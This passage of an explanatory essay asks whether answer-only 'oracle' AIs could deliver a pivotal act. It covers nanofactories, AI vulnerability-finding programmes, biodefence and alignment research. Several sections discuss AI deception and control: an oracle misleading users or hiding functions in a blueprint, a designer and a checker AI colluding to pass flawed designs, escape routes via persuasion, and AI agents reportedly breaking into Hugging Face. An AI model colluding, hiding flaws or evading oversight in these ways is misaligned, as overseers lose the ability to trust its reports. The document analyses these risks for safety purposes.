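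Rentosertib's final trial and approval alone should take longer than the two years *AGI Ruin* allows before several other developers catch up, so a pivotal act that depended on a new medicine would probably come too late. An act that depended on software or a treaty would face quite different delays, and we can't estimate their length from drug trials.

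## Could advanced nanotechnology arrive as a blueprint?

Critics of answer-only AI usually cite molecular nanotechnology, rather than medicines or treaties, as their example. The term refers to machines that build things by placing molecules one at a time. If an oracle could describe such machines completely, people might be able to build them, though no laboratory has come close to doing so.

### Drexler's factory

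The engineer K. Eric Drexler developed the idea in his doctoral thesis at MIT and then in a book, *Nanosystems* (1992). Chemists usually mix reactive molecules in a liquid or gas, where the molecules collide at random. Drexler proposed mechanosynthesis, in which computer-controlled machines would hold a reactive molecule and press it against a chosen spot on the object under construction, so that the reaction happens only there.

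Drexler summarised the book in an exchange of letters with the chemist Richard Smalley, published as *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003). His "nanofactory" would fit on a desk. Conveyors would carry molecules to tiny positioning devices, which would make small parts, and bigger devices would join these into larger parts until the product was big enough to hold. One possible product is another nanofactory. Drexler expected such factories to be very productive because moving parts that are a million times smaller can repeat their movements a million times as often, so each kilogram of machinery produces a million times as much.

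A group of researchers tried to build a nanofactory in the early 2000s. According to the Nanofactory Collaboration's *What is a Nanofactory?*, it would need electricity, cooling and a simple raw material such as natural gas. Anyone who controls these supplies could stop it.

In an earlier book, *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler also warned about microscopic machines that copy themselves. If they could run on what they found outdoors, nobody could stop them by cutting off their supplies. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, notes that in 2004 he and Chris Phoenix emphasised the advantages of desktop factories over such machines.

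Desktop factories could multiply quickly too. If every factory built another one each week, a single factory would become about a billion in thirty weeks. But people would have to supply all of them and could stop doing so at any point. Machines that copy themselves in the open would stop only when they ran out of energy or material, or when something destroyed them.

### Why Yudkowsky uses this example

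In item 2 of MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky claims that a sufficiently capable AI could start with made-to-order proteins and work up to much stronger self-copying machines with little experimentation. He chose nanotechnology because he thinks researchers have analysed it in enough detail to show that physics allows at least this much. A very capable AI might find something better, so his wider argument doesn't depend on this technology.

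The same machines appear in Yudkowsky's example of burning every GPU, which is meant to illustrate a level of power, not to propose a plan. In their 2021 conversation, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed doing this with self-copying machines released into the open air. Yudkowsky says these machines would be needlessly hard to align because they would have to find GPUs in a very complicated environment.

Defenders of oracles have another reason to reject the example of machines that find GPUs. Those machines would have to recognise GPUs and leave everything else alone without a person approving each decision, so the oracle would have designed a swarm of agents. A desktop factory is much closer to what the defenders have in mind, since it makes only what its program specifies.

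Yudkowsky thinks asking an AI to design nanotechnology is dangerous, but less dangerous than asking it to solve alignment. His safety standard is also lower than people often assume. In the preamble to *AGI Ruin*, he says he would accept an AI that completes a pivotal engineering task with less than a 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. A blueprint could meet that standard without being perfectly safe, but people would need good reason to believe the risk estimate.

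### Could the chemistry work?

Smalley, who had won a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, thought Drexler's machines were impossible. He had argued in 2001 that a machine's fingers would be too fat to control all the atoms in a reaction and too sticky to let go of them. Drexler replied that his machines had no such fingers and would instead position whole reactive molecules, as enzymes and ribosomes do. The atoms in each molecule would hold one another in place.

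Smalley then asked what kind of chemistry the machines would use. Enzymes need water, he wrote, and nothing that works in water can make steel or a crystal of silicon. Drexler answered that he had meant a factory without enzymes, in which conveyors bring the molecules together and keep unwanted ones apart. Smalley agreed that pressing molecules together causes a reaction, but thought it would usually be the wrong one and that very few reactions would work reliably.

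His argument about water was too strong. The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006) points out that the protein complex that makes oxygen in photosynthesis does not work in a watery environment, and that engineers have modified enzymes to work outside the conditions of a living cell. In a 2004 letter reprinted in the Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, Drexler said he had found no scientist who would endorse the claim that controlled chemical synthesis requires water.

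Smalley's point about the short list was better, because only experiments could show how long the list is, and neither man had any to offer. Smalley's objections concern one way of building things, as *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* notes, and do not rule out self-copying in general. Bacteria copy themselves, and the ribosomes inside them join amino acids in an order set by a genetic program. But nobody has shown that people can make similar machines from much stronger materials.

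The Council's report, which reviewed American nanotechnology research for the government, sided with neither of them. Its committee found that Drexler's arguments used accepted science but described machines that nobody could yet make. It compared his work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on space travel by rocket, written decades before rockets reached the Moon, and to studies of space elevators, which nobody has built.

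The committee concluded that nobody could reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient such factories might become. It recommended funding researchers who could connect the theory to experiments.

### What happened when researchers tried

In *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal (2023) looked into what had become of those experiments. The title uses Yudkowsky's phrase for the self-copying machines. "Diamondoid" refers to small, rigid cages of carbon and hydrogen, although some supporters of nanotechnology use it for almost any stiff material.

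The Nanofactory Collaboration planned to place atoms on diamond, then build complex structures, run many machines in parallel, and finally build a factory. It hoped to finish the first three stages by 2023 and to sell factories by 2030. Nearly all its members worked on theory.

titotal describes one of their simulations, in which a tool carries a pair of carbon atoms to a diamond surface and tries to leave them there. The energies are in electronvolts. Breaking an ordinary bond between two carbon atoms takes about 3.6.

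- The tool was stable on its own. But two tools that touched could fuse, and one could also pull hydrogen off the other, which would ruin it.
- Lowering the carbon onto the surface released about 3 electronvolts, so it would attach easily.
- Pulling the tool away without the carbon took about 5 electronvolts, and it took less energy to pull the carbon back up as well.
- When the team simulated the movement, a tool with a germanium tip failed to leave the carbon behind in four of five attempts. A silicon tip failed every time.

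A later paper by the theorists reported that a more advanced simulation of the germanium tool succeeded every time. titotal doubted this result but did not feel qualified to settle the question.

Philip Moriarty, who had begun as a critic of the idea, led the only experimental team, at the University of Nottingham. The team never tested the tool because they could not see the diamond surface well enough. After ten months they had a few blurred images. An atomic force microscope scans a surface with a very sharp tip, and diamond is so hard that it damages the tip. On silicon, the researchers could repair the tip in place, but with diamond they had to move it to a metal sample for repair and then back.

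Moriarty's team moved to silicon and used the tip to operate a tiny mechanical switch, but did not add any atoms to the surface. The collaboration seems to have ended in the early 2010s without placing a single pair of carbon atoms on diamond.

This is strong evidence that the work is difficult, but weak evidence that it is impossible. One small team worked on diamond for less than a year, and the collaboration had much less money than it wanted. titotal later wrote in a comment under *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* that the review was meant to examine one proposed weapon, not to refute AI risk as a whole.

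Other approaches have gone further. By 2006, according to the National Research Council, researchers could remove chosen hydrogen atoms from a silicon surface and put single phosphorus atoms in the gaps. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* also mentions a British team that used a chemical arm to pick up, move and put down a molecule, and researchers who folded DNA into boxes and other shapes. But Moriarty said in 2023 that nobody had yet used a microscope tip to assemble even a simple three-dimensional structure from atoms.

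Protein design has advanced quickly since the Council's report. David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing new proteins by computer. His laboratory had already made proteins that assemble into an axle inside a ring, although nothing drove the axle in a chosen direction. In 2025 it reported enzymes designed from scratch that carry out a reaction with several steps. It found these enzymes by making and testing many candidates. These are useful components, but a programmable factory would need many kinds of component to work together, and no laboratory has reported building such a factory.

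### Would a much more capable AI change the estimate?

titotal guessed that nanofactories were at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if they were possible at all. Supporters have certainly been too optimistic before. In 1999 Yudkowsky expected molecular nanotechnology by 2010.

A commenter on the review objected that the rate of human research was irrelevant and that the question was whether a million superintelligent AIs could succeed within a few years. The commenter and the reviewer then compared their guesses.

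| Question | Commenter | titotal |
|---|---|---|
| Can a general-purpose, self-copying diamondoid factory exist? | about 80% | 0–10% |
| Can some self-copying machine, of any material, outdo living things? | about 95%, if it must do so dramatically | above 95%, but unsure by how much |
| Could a million superintelligent AIs build an impressive one within a few years? | about 50% | unlikely |

The commenter admitted making up the 50 per cent figure and suspected titotal of doing the same. The table is still useful because it shows where they disagree. Neither doubts that machines better than bacteria can exist in some material, so they mainly disagree about how long it would take to find one.

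titotal expects experiments to be the bottleneck. If the AIs rely on people in laboratories, the work goes at a human pace. If they want to avoid this, they first need automated laboratories, which people would have to build. The commenter thought an obedient country could build such laboratories in a year or two, with people simply following the AIs' instructions. An oracle's users would have one advantage over the hostile AIs in this discussion, since they could order equipment openly. But they would lose much of the speed if they stopped to understand each instruction, as the case for using an oracle requires.

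The commenter also argued that someone in 1600 who assumed progress would stay as slow as it was then would have put aircraft thousands of years away. titotal replied that an estimate of at least a hundred years would have been correct, and that most grand ideas fail or disappoint. The history of aircraft can't settle the disagreement, because people forget most of the inventions that didn't work.

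### How much could calculation settle?

A blueprint would depend on accurate predictions. Yudkowsky points out that AlphaFold 2 can predict how proteins fold, which critics used to doubt an AI could do. But AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 protein structures that biologists had worked out by experiment. There is no comparable collection of successful reactions between a tool and a diamond surface, so an AI would have to rely much more on physics.

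Physicists know the equations that govern atoms and electrons, but they can't solve them exactly for more than a few particles. They use approximations, which are often good enough to show whether a structure is stable. The National Research Council warned that knowing a structure is stable doesn't show how to build it, just as knowing an arch will stand doesn't show how to hold up the stones until the last one is in place.

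Predicting how fast a reaction happens is harder. The rate is roughly proportional to

e^(−*E*/*kT*)

where *E* is the energy barrier the molecules must cross and *kT* is a measure of thermal energy, about 0.026 electronvolts at room temperature. If a calculation gets the barrier wrong by 0.1 electronvolts, the predicted rate is wrong by a factor of about 50. An error of 0.2 makes it wrong by a factor of more than 2,000.

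Designers can reduce this problem by choosing reactions with large margins. If the barrier to the wanted reaction is one electronvolt lower than the barrier to any unwanted one, an error of 0.2 electronvolts hardly matters. Drexler relies on this freedom to choose when he tells Smalley that an engineer who gets the wrong product can change the conditions or make something else. A very capable AI could search far more combinations than people can and offer only those with a wide margin. This is probably the best reason to think calculation could replace much of the testing.

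It would not have solved Moriarty's problem. His team failed because of damaged tips and poor surfaces, which the simulation of the tool did not include. An oracle could model these too if someone, or the oracle itself, thought to include them. But it would need to know how the real equipment behaves, and some of that knowledge may exist only in the habits of experienced technicians, or may not exist at all.

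Small errors also build up as the number of parts grows. The National Research Council made this point about self-assembly, in which parts join by themselves and nothing corrects a mistake. Suppose each part has a one-in-a-million chance of being in the wrong place, and a single mistake ruins the machine.

| Number of parts | Chance that the machine works |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99.9% |
| 100,000 | 90% |
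| 1,000,000 | 37% |
| 10,000,000 | 0.005% |

Biology and industry avoid this by checking as they go. If people built the million-part machine from a thousand modules of a thousand parts each, they could throw away the one module in a thousand that is faulty. If joining each module to the rest also had a one-in-a-million chance of error, the finished machine would work about 99.9 per cent of the time. This requires a way to recognise faulty modules, which the Nottingham team lacked on diamond.

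How much people learn from a failed build also depends on what they can see. If a machine with a thousand parts does nothing, they have learned little. If only one part is faulty and they can test any group of parts separately, they can find it in about ten tests by ruling out half the remaining parts each time. If they can only rebuild the whole machine and try again, they may learn almost nothing from each failure.

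The first working factory would therefore probably come from a long series of questions and experiments, as Soares argued about difficult plans in general. If it took a hundred experiments in a row, each lasting two weeks, the work would take almost four years. That is much faster than titotal's estimate of 60 years, but about twice as long as rival developers would need to catch up, according to *AGI Ruin*. Better simulations could remove half of the experiments and bring the total under two years.

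### What could go wrong with a blueprint?

An oracle could mislead people about what they are building. They would have to decide whether to spend a great deal of money on a machine they do not fully understand, and they would probably rely on the oracle's account of the machine's risks. Drawings give the oracle few opportunities to persuade anyone, so users could ask for only a specification and have other people estimate the risks, although those estimates would be less informed than the oracle's.

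The design could also hide something. If a factory has a million parts and the oracle chooses each one from about a thousand types, its choices amount to roughly ten million bits, compared with 864 bits for the 200-unit protein discussed earlier. People could make inspection much easier by requiring the design to reuse the same modules. If a factory consisted of a thousand identical modules, they would only need to examine one module and the instructions for arranging the copies.

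People could also test a desktop factory reversibly, by having it make a simple object, examining the object, and cutting the power if anything looked wrong. They can't do this with machines meant to copy themselves in the open, because a test in a sealed room would not show how the machines behave outside it, and nobody could recall them if the first release went badly. Yudkowsky describes this situation in item 3, where people have to get everything right on the first dangerous try.

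Dual use is the hardest of these dangers to reduce. A factory that can build almost anything can build weapons, even if the oracle was honest and the inspectors found every flaw. Its makers could design it to accept only approved programs, but anyone who stole the blueprint could try to remove that restriction, and anyone with a working factory might be able to use it to build unrestricted ones. Drexler warned of such abuse from the beginning and concluded that America and its allies should develop the technology first. In his letters to Smalley, he wrote that failing to do so would amount to unilateral disarmament. Several governments could reason the same way and end up racing each other, which would leave less time for the tests that make a desktop factory safer.

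A desktop factory would probably be transformative if it worked as Drexler hopes, because it would change how people make nearly everything. It would not be pivotal by itself, because its owners would still have to decide what to make with it and how to use those products to stop other AI projects.

### Could narrow AIs design it in stages?

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) later proposed a way to get very difficult designs without a single powerful designer. Many AI services would each perform a limited task. Together they could do everything people expect from a general AI, including developing new services, but no single one would pursue a broad goal.

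Drexler's detailed example is medical research. Soares had imagined a superintelligent AI that is told to cure cancer and steals resources or kidnaps people for experiments. Drexler answers that it would not be sensible to build one AI for the whole task. Separate systems would develop techniques, model cells, run experiments and compare proposals, while people decided what to fund and what to try on patients. He adds that radically better tools, including molecular ones, would not change this arrangement.

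For a nanofactory, one service could suggest reactions, another could calculate whether a part is stable, and another could look for flaws. People would build and test each part before asking for the next. In his letters to Smalley, Drexler had already suggested starting with simple molecular machines and using each generation to gain more control over the next. Working in stages would let people discard faulty parts and trace a failure to the stage that caused it.

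But testing the parts separately is not enough. The carbon-placing tool in titotal's review was stable alone but failed when it met another tool. A machine with a thousand types of part has 499,500 possible pairs of different types, and some problems appear only when three or more parts interact. A hostile designer could also divide a harmful function among several harmless-looking parts. People can limit these risks by keeping most parts physically apart and testing every point where they meet, but some service or person still has to understand the whole machine.

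AI development since 2019 has only partly followed Drexler's model. In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, he wrote that the abstract model still fitted reality quite well, although language models were very unlike anything he had expected. Language models are less specialised than the services he described. ARIA stopped funding specialised AIs because general ones were improving so quickly, and OpenAI used a version of its main general-purpose model for its mathematical results. A company can still give such a model one small task at a time, but the model keeps its other abilities.

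### Would the checker side with the designer?

Drexler wants AIs to criticise one another's proposals, and he thinks this could work even if they are superintelligent. Item 35 of *AGI Ruin* disputes this with an example in which a designer and a checker agree to share the universe. Their deal doesn't require hidden code in the design, because the designer can commit itself to give half the universe to any checker that approves its design, even if the designer doesn't know what the checker wants. A checker that can verify this commitment gains more by approving the design than by reporting it.

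The deal works only if the checker is capable enough to verify the commitment and cares about what happens long after its task ends. An offer of half a universe would not motivate a service that only calculates whether molecules are stable and has no other aims.

People could also make it risky for a checker to hide flaws, by planting some in many designs and penalising any checker that missed one. If the checker could not distinguish planted flaws from the designer's, it would have to report both. But flaws that people invent may look different from those of a far more capable designer, and a clever checker might learn to report only the planted ones.

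Drexler also considers what to do if nobody trusts any of the powerful AIs available. Researchers could go back to copies saved early in development and have many different systems compete to produce the smallest possible new learning system. A very small system has little room for hidden knowledge or elaborate plans. Researchers could then teach it only what its task requires, such as how to check molecular designs.

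This would make a secret agreement harder, though a simple harmful goal takes very little space to store. The new checker would also have to become good enough to judge the design. Drexler thinks it can do so and remain focused on its task, while Yudkowsky expects the necessary abilities to bring others with them. Researchers could test part of this disagreement now by planting flaws in ordinary engineering designs and seeing whether AIs with a reason to hide the flaws do so. But good results with today's AIs would be weak evidence about checkers that can verify each other's commitments, which are the kind item 35 describes.

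## Could narrow answers give defence a decisive lead?

A nanofactory could make weapons as easily as medicines, so people with access to an oracle might prefer to ask it for technologies that mainly protect. Such a technology would be decisive if its widespread use made nearly every attack of a certain kind fail for years, at a price defenders could afford. Vaccination did this to smallpox, which killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century and has killed nobody since 1978.

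How good a defence has to be depends on what it has to stop. A hacker may need only one flaw that the defenders missed, so fixing 99 per cent of the flaws may not be enough. A defence against a pathogen can be less complete. If each infected person would infect three others, an outbreak dies out once people prevent more than two thirds of those infections. A hostile AI would be the hardest to stop, because it could look for any route left open, including ones nobody had thought of.

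### The AI Cyber Challenge

Software is the most favourable case for an oracle, because engineers can check its answers quickly. They can reproduce a reported flaw, apply the suggested patch, and see whether the flaw has gone and the program still works.

DARPA, the American military's research agency, tested how well AI can find and patch software flaws in a two-year contest. In the final, seven teams let their systems search open-source programs, whose code anyone can read, for about 143 hours without human help. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems together found 54 of the 63 flaws the organisers had planted (86 per cent) and patched 43 (68 per cent), up from 37 per cent found and 25 per cent patched in the semi-final a year earlier. In the final, they took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch, and each task cost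 about $152. The total bill for computing and AI models was $359,000, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*.

The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 of these and 11 patches for them, all in programs written in Java. *SoK*, a detailed study of the final by Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), counts 25 such flaws, 12 of which the teams patched. DARPA then paid finalists to search other important software, where they had found 83 flaws by March 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

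These systems were agents, since they ran programs and chose their own next steps. But they produced reports and patches, which people could check before using, and an oracle could produce the same kind of answer.

However, the check can pass faulty patches. Zhang and colleagues asked two simpler AI tools to fix the planted flaws, and security experts reviewed the patches that passed every automatic test. The experts rejected 38 per cent of one tool's patches and 46 per cent of the other's. Even the more accurate finalists got 16 to 21 per cent of their patches wrong. One patch stopped an image program from crashing but gave pictures the wrong colours along their edges. Others stopped an endless loop by limiting how often it could repeat, which left the original mistake in place.

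These errors are specification gaps, because the tests covered the crash and some normal functions but not everything users care about. A formal proof like the one for seL4 could rule out more of them, but few programs have one.

### What defenders found and fixed in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could find flaws in important software before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by late May the organisations had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Claude model. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in June that about 150 more organisations would join.

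Mozilla could act quickly because it controls its own code. Many open-source programs depend on volunteer maintainers, and their fixes came much more slowly. Anthropic publishes a running count of the flaws its models find in these programs. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) reported the count for May, and Anthropic (2026) updated it in November.

| Flaws in open-source programs | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
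|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Anthropic's models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

Between these dates, maintainers received about 21 reports a day and patched about three flaws a day. Unpatched reports roughly tripled, from 1,500 to 4,500. Some of these reports are probably false alarms, because Anthropic sent maintainers 3,225 findings without an outside check. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 reports and had examined 34 of them by early November. He concluded that 19 were not security flaws and confirmed six as minor.

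Anthropic also keeps a public ledger of individual findings, and outside counts of its fixes look even worse. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that only 202 findings were marked as fixed there in September. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) puts the figure at 217 by November. The ledger and the running count disagree, but both show that people fixed only a small share of what the models found.

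VulnCheck, a security company, also reports that attackers have used only 2 of the 442 published flaws it credits Anthropic with finding. The number could be low because most of the flaws were of little use to attackers, or because defenders fixed the dangerous ones in time, so we can't tell from it whether the project worked.

OpenAI runs a similar programme called Daybreak. *OpenAI Expands Daybreak to Help Defenders Patch Flaws* (Mascellino, 2026) reports the company's own figure, from before GPT-6 Astra, of over 500,000 findings logged as fixed across 30,000 codebases. OpenAI says that Astra later found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system, and combined them into working attacks. This account doesn't show how many flaws defenders have fixed with Astra's help.

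### From a patch to a protected user

OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) states that "discovery alone does not protect users", and a patch protects them only once it is installed. Anthropic reports that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average, and that some maintainers asked the company to report flaws more slowly because they could not keep up. It also notes that users may not have installed the patches it counts. The credit-rating agency Moody's found that flaws attackers are already exploiting typically take three months to patch, according to a headline in *Infosecurity Magazine*.

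The delay is more dangerous now because a published patch also shows attackers where the flaw was. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Launches Daybreak for AI-Powered Vulnerability Detection and Patch Validation* (2026) quotes security researcher Himanshu Anand, who says AI can turn a patch into a working attack in 30 minutes. Suppose half of the remaining users install a patch each month. Cutting the attackers' preparation time from a month to 30 minutes would then reduce the share of users protected before the first attack from half to almost none.

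Automatic updates shorten this delay for browsers and phones. They help less with hospital equipment or power stations, whose operators often have to test an update before installing it.

### Who gets the answers?

The models that find flaws for defenders can also attack. The UK's AI Security Institute tested two of them on a simulated company network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in two, according to IDM's *OpenAI Daybreak Joins AI Cybersecurity Arms Race*. By late May, Anthropic had reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to solve both of the institute's simulated networks from start to finish. A simulation can't show how a model would do against an alert security team, but whoever has such a model can clearly use it for more than repairs.

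AI companies have responded by limiting who can ask for what. In August 2026, OpenAI suspected that its Astra model had reached the level it calls "Critical". That level, as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI has paused work on its Astra AI model*, includes a model that can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI paused the internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, and later kept the most advanced cyber functions out of the standard version.

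Restrictions like this can greatly reduce the share of requests a model answers. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) compares two versions of an earlier OpenAI model. The version for approved specialists answered 95 per cent of requests for advanced cybersecurity work, and the general version answered 1.5 per cent.

Restrictions on models can also leave defenders without help. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, the staff who responded could not use the best models, according to a security specialist quoted by ITPro. A head start also lasts only until someone releases an equally capable model without restrictions, and Anthropic expects many companies to have such models soon. In April the Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit, warned that attackers would gain "disproportionate benefit" from them because organisations had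 not planned to patch so many flaws at once (IT Brew, *With Project Glasswing, CSA warns IT pros to prepare*, 2026).

### Why more searching can help attackers first

In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe developed a theory that fits this situation. It describes how the balance between attack and defence changes when both sides invest more. In their simple models of invasions and software attacks, extra investment favours attackers at first and defenders later. For example, a small army leaves gaps in a long border, which an invader with a few more soldiers can exploit. The gaps disappear once the defenders have enough soldiers to cover the whole border.

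An invented example shows how this works for software. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and each side independently finds any given flaw with probability *p*. Attackers can use a flaw if they find it and the defenders don't, so if defenders immediately fix everything they find, the average number of usable flaws is

100 × *p* × (1 − *p*).

The last column of the table instead shows the results if defenders have fixed only one in eight of the flaws they found, roughly the share of Anthropic's reports that maintainers had patched by November.

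| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Usable flaws if defenders fix all they find | Chance that attackers have at least one | Usable flaws if defenders fix one in eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 63% | 1 |
| 10% | 9 | over 99.9% | 10 |
| 50% | 25 | over 99.9% | 47 |
| 90% | 9 | over 99.9% | 80 |
| 99% | 1 | 63% | 87 |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 10% | 87 |

If defenders fix every flaw they find, attackers do best when each side finds half the flaws. Above half, the defence gains when both sides search better, but attackers will probably still have a usable flaw until both sides can find almost all of them. If defenders fix only one in eight of the flaws they find, better searching by both sides never helps the defence. An oracle that only finds flaws could therefore make software less safe, while one that also writes patches maintainers can quickly trust might make it safer.

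The one-in-eight figure should rise as maintainers work through their reports, so the last column illustrates the effect of delay and is not a forecast. The example also leaves out defenders' ability to search new code before they release it, when attackers have not seen it and no user has to install a fix. This advantage is the best reason to expect AI to favour defence in the long run, as Anthropic also predicts.

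### Defences against disease

Biological defences differ from software in two ways. People can't check them as fast, but the defences don't have to be nearly as complete.

A better design tool would have saved little time in making the first COVID-19 vaccines. Moderna and American government scientists settled on their vaccine's design on 13 January 2020, two days after researchers in China shared the virus's genetic sequence. American regulators authorised the vaccine in December, after eleven months of tests, trials and preparation for production. An oracle could save more time by designing vaccines before an outbreak, such as one that protects against a whole family of viruses. Computer-designed vaccines can work. In 2022, South Korea approved one against COVID-19, built around a protein particle designed at the University of Washington.

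Antibodies can protect people sooner than a vaccine, because the body does not have to make its own first. But an antibody usually binds to one small part of a pathogen, and a mutation there can make it useless.

Detection can be more general, because it can work without choosing a pathogen to look for beforehand. The Nucleic Acid Observatory, an American research project, sequences genetic material in wastewater and looks for signs of new pathogens, including sequences that become common unusually fast. If infections double every four days, finding an outbreak 16 days earlier means finding it when a sixteenth as many people have caught the disease.

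Cleaning the air works against nearly all pathogens that spread through it, whether or not anyone has identified them. Suppose the ventilation in a room replaces the air *a* times an hour, and lamps or filters remove germs as quickly as *b* further replacements would. If the air mixes well and germs enter at a steady rate, the share of airborne germs that remains is

*a* / (*a* + *b*).

In *Far-UVC (222 nm) efficiently inactivates an airborne pathogen in a room-sized chamber*, Eadie and colleagues (2022) tested a type of ultraviolet lamp that barely penetrates the skin. The ventilation replaced the air three times an hour, and the lamps added the equivalent of another 184 replacements an hour. About 1.6 per cent of the airborne bacteria remained.

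That was one species of bacteria in a test chamber. The lamps also produce some ozone, and researchers have little evidence about decades of exposure. People also catch diseases in places without lamps. If each patient would otherwise infect three others, and perfectly clean air in rooms with lamps prevents half of those infections, each patient still infects 1.5 people and the outbreak keeps growing. Masks or a partly effective vaccine could then bring that number below one, so no single measure has to be decisive.

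These defences also differ in whether they have a harmful twin, meaning a dangerous use of the same knowledge or tool.

| Defence | Harmful twin |
|---|---|
| Vaccines against future variants | Serious: knowing how a virus could escape immunity might help someone make a worse one |
| Antibodies | Moderate: the antibody is not a weapon, but a general protein-design tool might also design toxins |
| Detection of new pathogens | Slight: the main risk is to privacy |
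| Masks, filters and lamps | Almost none |

A harmful tool can be very similar to a useful one. When researchers changed the scoring in a drug-discovery model, it proposed toxic molecules. People can reduce this risk by asking an oracle for one finished vaccine instead of a general method or a list of dangerous mutations.

People least need an oracle for the safest items in the table. Filters and lamps already exist, and the main obstacles are cost, installation and the lack of long-term safety studies. An oracle might suggest a cheaper lamp, but governments and building owners could start without that help.

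### Is a decisive shield also a sword?

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, made the best-known case for favouring defensive technology in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He points to Switzerland, whose mountains have helped it defend itself and keep a decentralised government. He argues that when defence is easy, people can live safely without giving anyone the power to decide who is dangerous. This makes him suspicious of plans for a single laboratory or government to take control of advanced AI. He would rather speed up vaccines, air cleaning, secure software and tools that help people judge what is true.

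One objection is that any defence strong enough to be decisive is also decisive in attack. For example, a country with a perfect missile shield could strike first without fearing retaliation. Partly for this reason, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defences. Similarly, a government that had secretly vaccinated its own population could release a pathogen at much less risk to itself.

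But in both examples only one side has the defence. If every country had a perfect shield, a first strike would achieve nothing. Clean air in one city doesn't threaten the next. The objection is strong when owners can keep a defence to themselves, but weak when everyone shares it. Most of the technologies Buterin favours are easy to share in principle.

Sharing them takes money and effort. Large companies can fix their own programs within weeks, while volunteers and small hospitals fall behind. OpenAI has promised $1 billion of subsidised access to its cyber tools over six months for local governments, operators of essential services, open-source maintainers and others. But access alone does not give maintainers more time to fix their software.

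Software also shows that the objection doesn't apply to all answers. A report of a flaw helps whichever side uses it first. A patch helps attackers until users install it, but then it protects those users from that flaw whatever attackers know. A proof that a program has no flaws of a certain kind gives attackers nothing to use, if its assumptions are right.

### Could defence stop a dangerous AI project?

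A pivotal act has to stop people from building a catastrophic AI, and those people may attack nobody while they build it. Clean air, good vaccines and patched browsers wouldn't make it any harder for a developer to train one. To stop a developer who refuses to cooperate, someone has to find the project and shut it down. Whoever can shut down any data centre in the world can also shut down a rival country's banks and hospitals. The objection about shields and swords therefore applies much better to pivotal defences than to vaccines or lamps.

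Defenders could instead let such an AI be built and try to make the world tough enough to survive it. Secure software would help against the AIs of 2026, as the break-in at Hugging Face suggests, and would also keep an oracle more safely confined. But besides using software and pathogens, a far more capable AI could persuade people, pay them, or use a technology nobody had prepared for. If there are five such routes and each defence independently has a 90 per cent chance of holding, the chance that all five hold is only 59 per cent, and the AI could try the weakest one first. Yudkowsky would add that people can't list all the routes.

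Critch's "AI immune system" combines both approaches. Its more secure internet is ordinary defence and would be useful even if incomplete. Its devices for disabling hardware might stop a hostile AI that has already escaped, but they would give whoever controlled them the power to destroy other people's computers.

Better security could also help indirectly by stopping thieves from copying the leading developer's AI. Rivals would then have to train their own, which may take them longer than the two years that *AGI Ruin* predicts. The extra time would be valuable if people used it well, but it would not permanently prevent anyone from building a dangerous AI.

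Narrow defensive answers could therefore save many lives and make the world much harder to damage, but none considered here would be pivotal. Buterin does not rely on them alone. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), he discusses an emergency option to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two, to give humanity more time to prepare. Governments would have to agree to this, and a better lamp or patch would not get them to agree.

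## Could answers help people make AI safe or agree to slow it down?

Better defences wouldn't stop dangerous AI projects, so some researchers would rather use an oracle to address the dangers of AI directly. It could help them with alignment research, design instruments that let governments check whether other countries are keeping an agreement to limit AI, or speed up work on making people more intelligent so that they could solve the problem themselves. In each case it matters whether people can check the answers, how capable the AI has to be, and whether the answers would stop anyone else from building a catastrophic AI.

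### Alignment research as a question for an oracle

In 2021, Richard Ngo suggested that AIs could do alignment research, and he hoped they would become good enough to help before they became dangerous. Yudkowsky objected that this research requires thinking about AI code and human psychology, while he expected the first workable alignment method to consist mostly of keeping the AI from thinking about dangerous subjects it didn't need. Soares thought building an oracle that does alignment research looked harder than doing the research without one.

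Their worry makes sense for an oracle, because an oracle that knew only chemistry could not manipulate its readers or hide a flaw in AI code.

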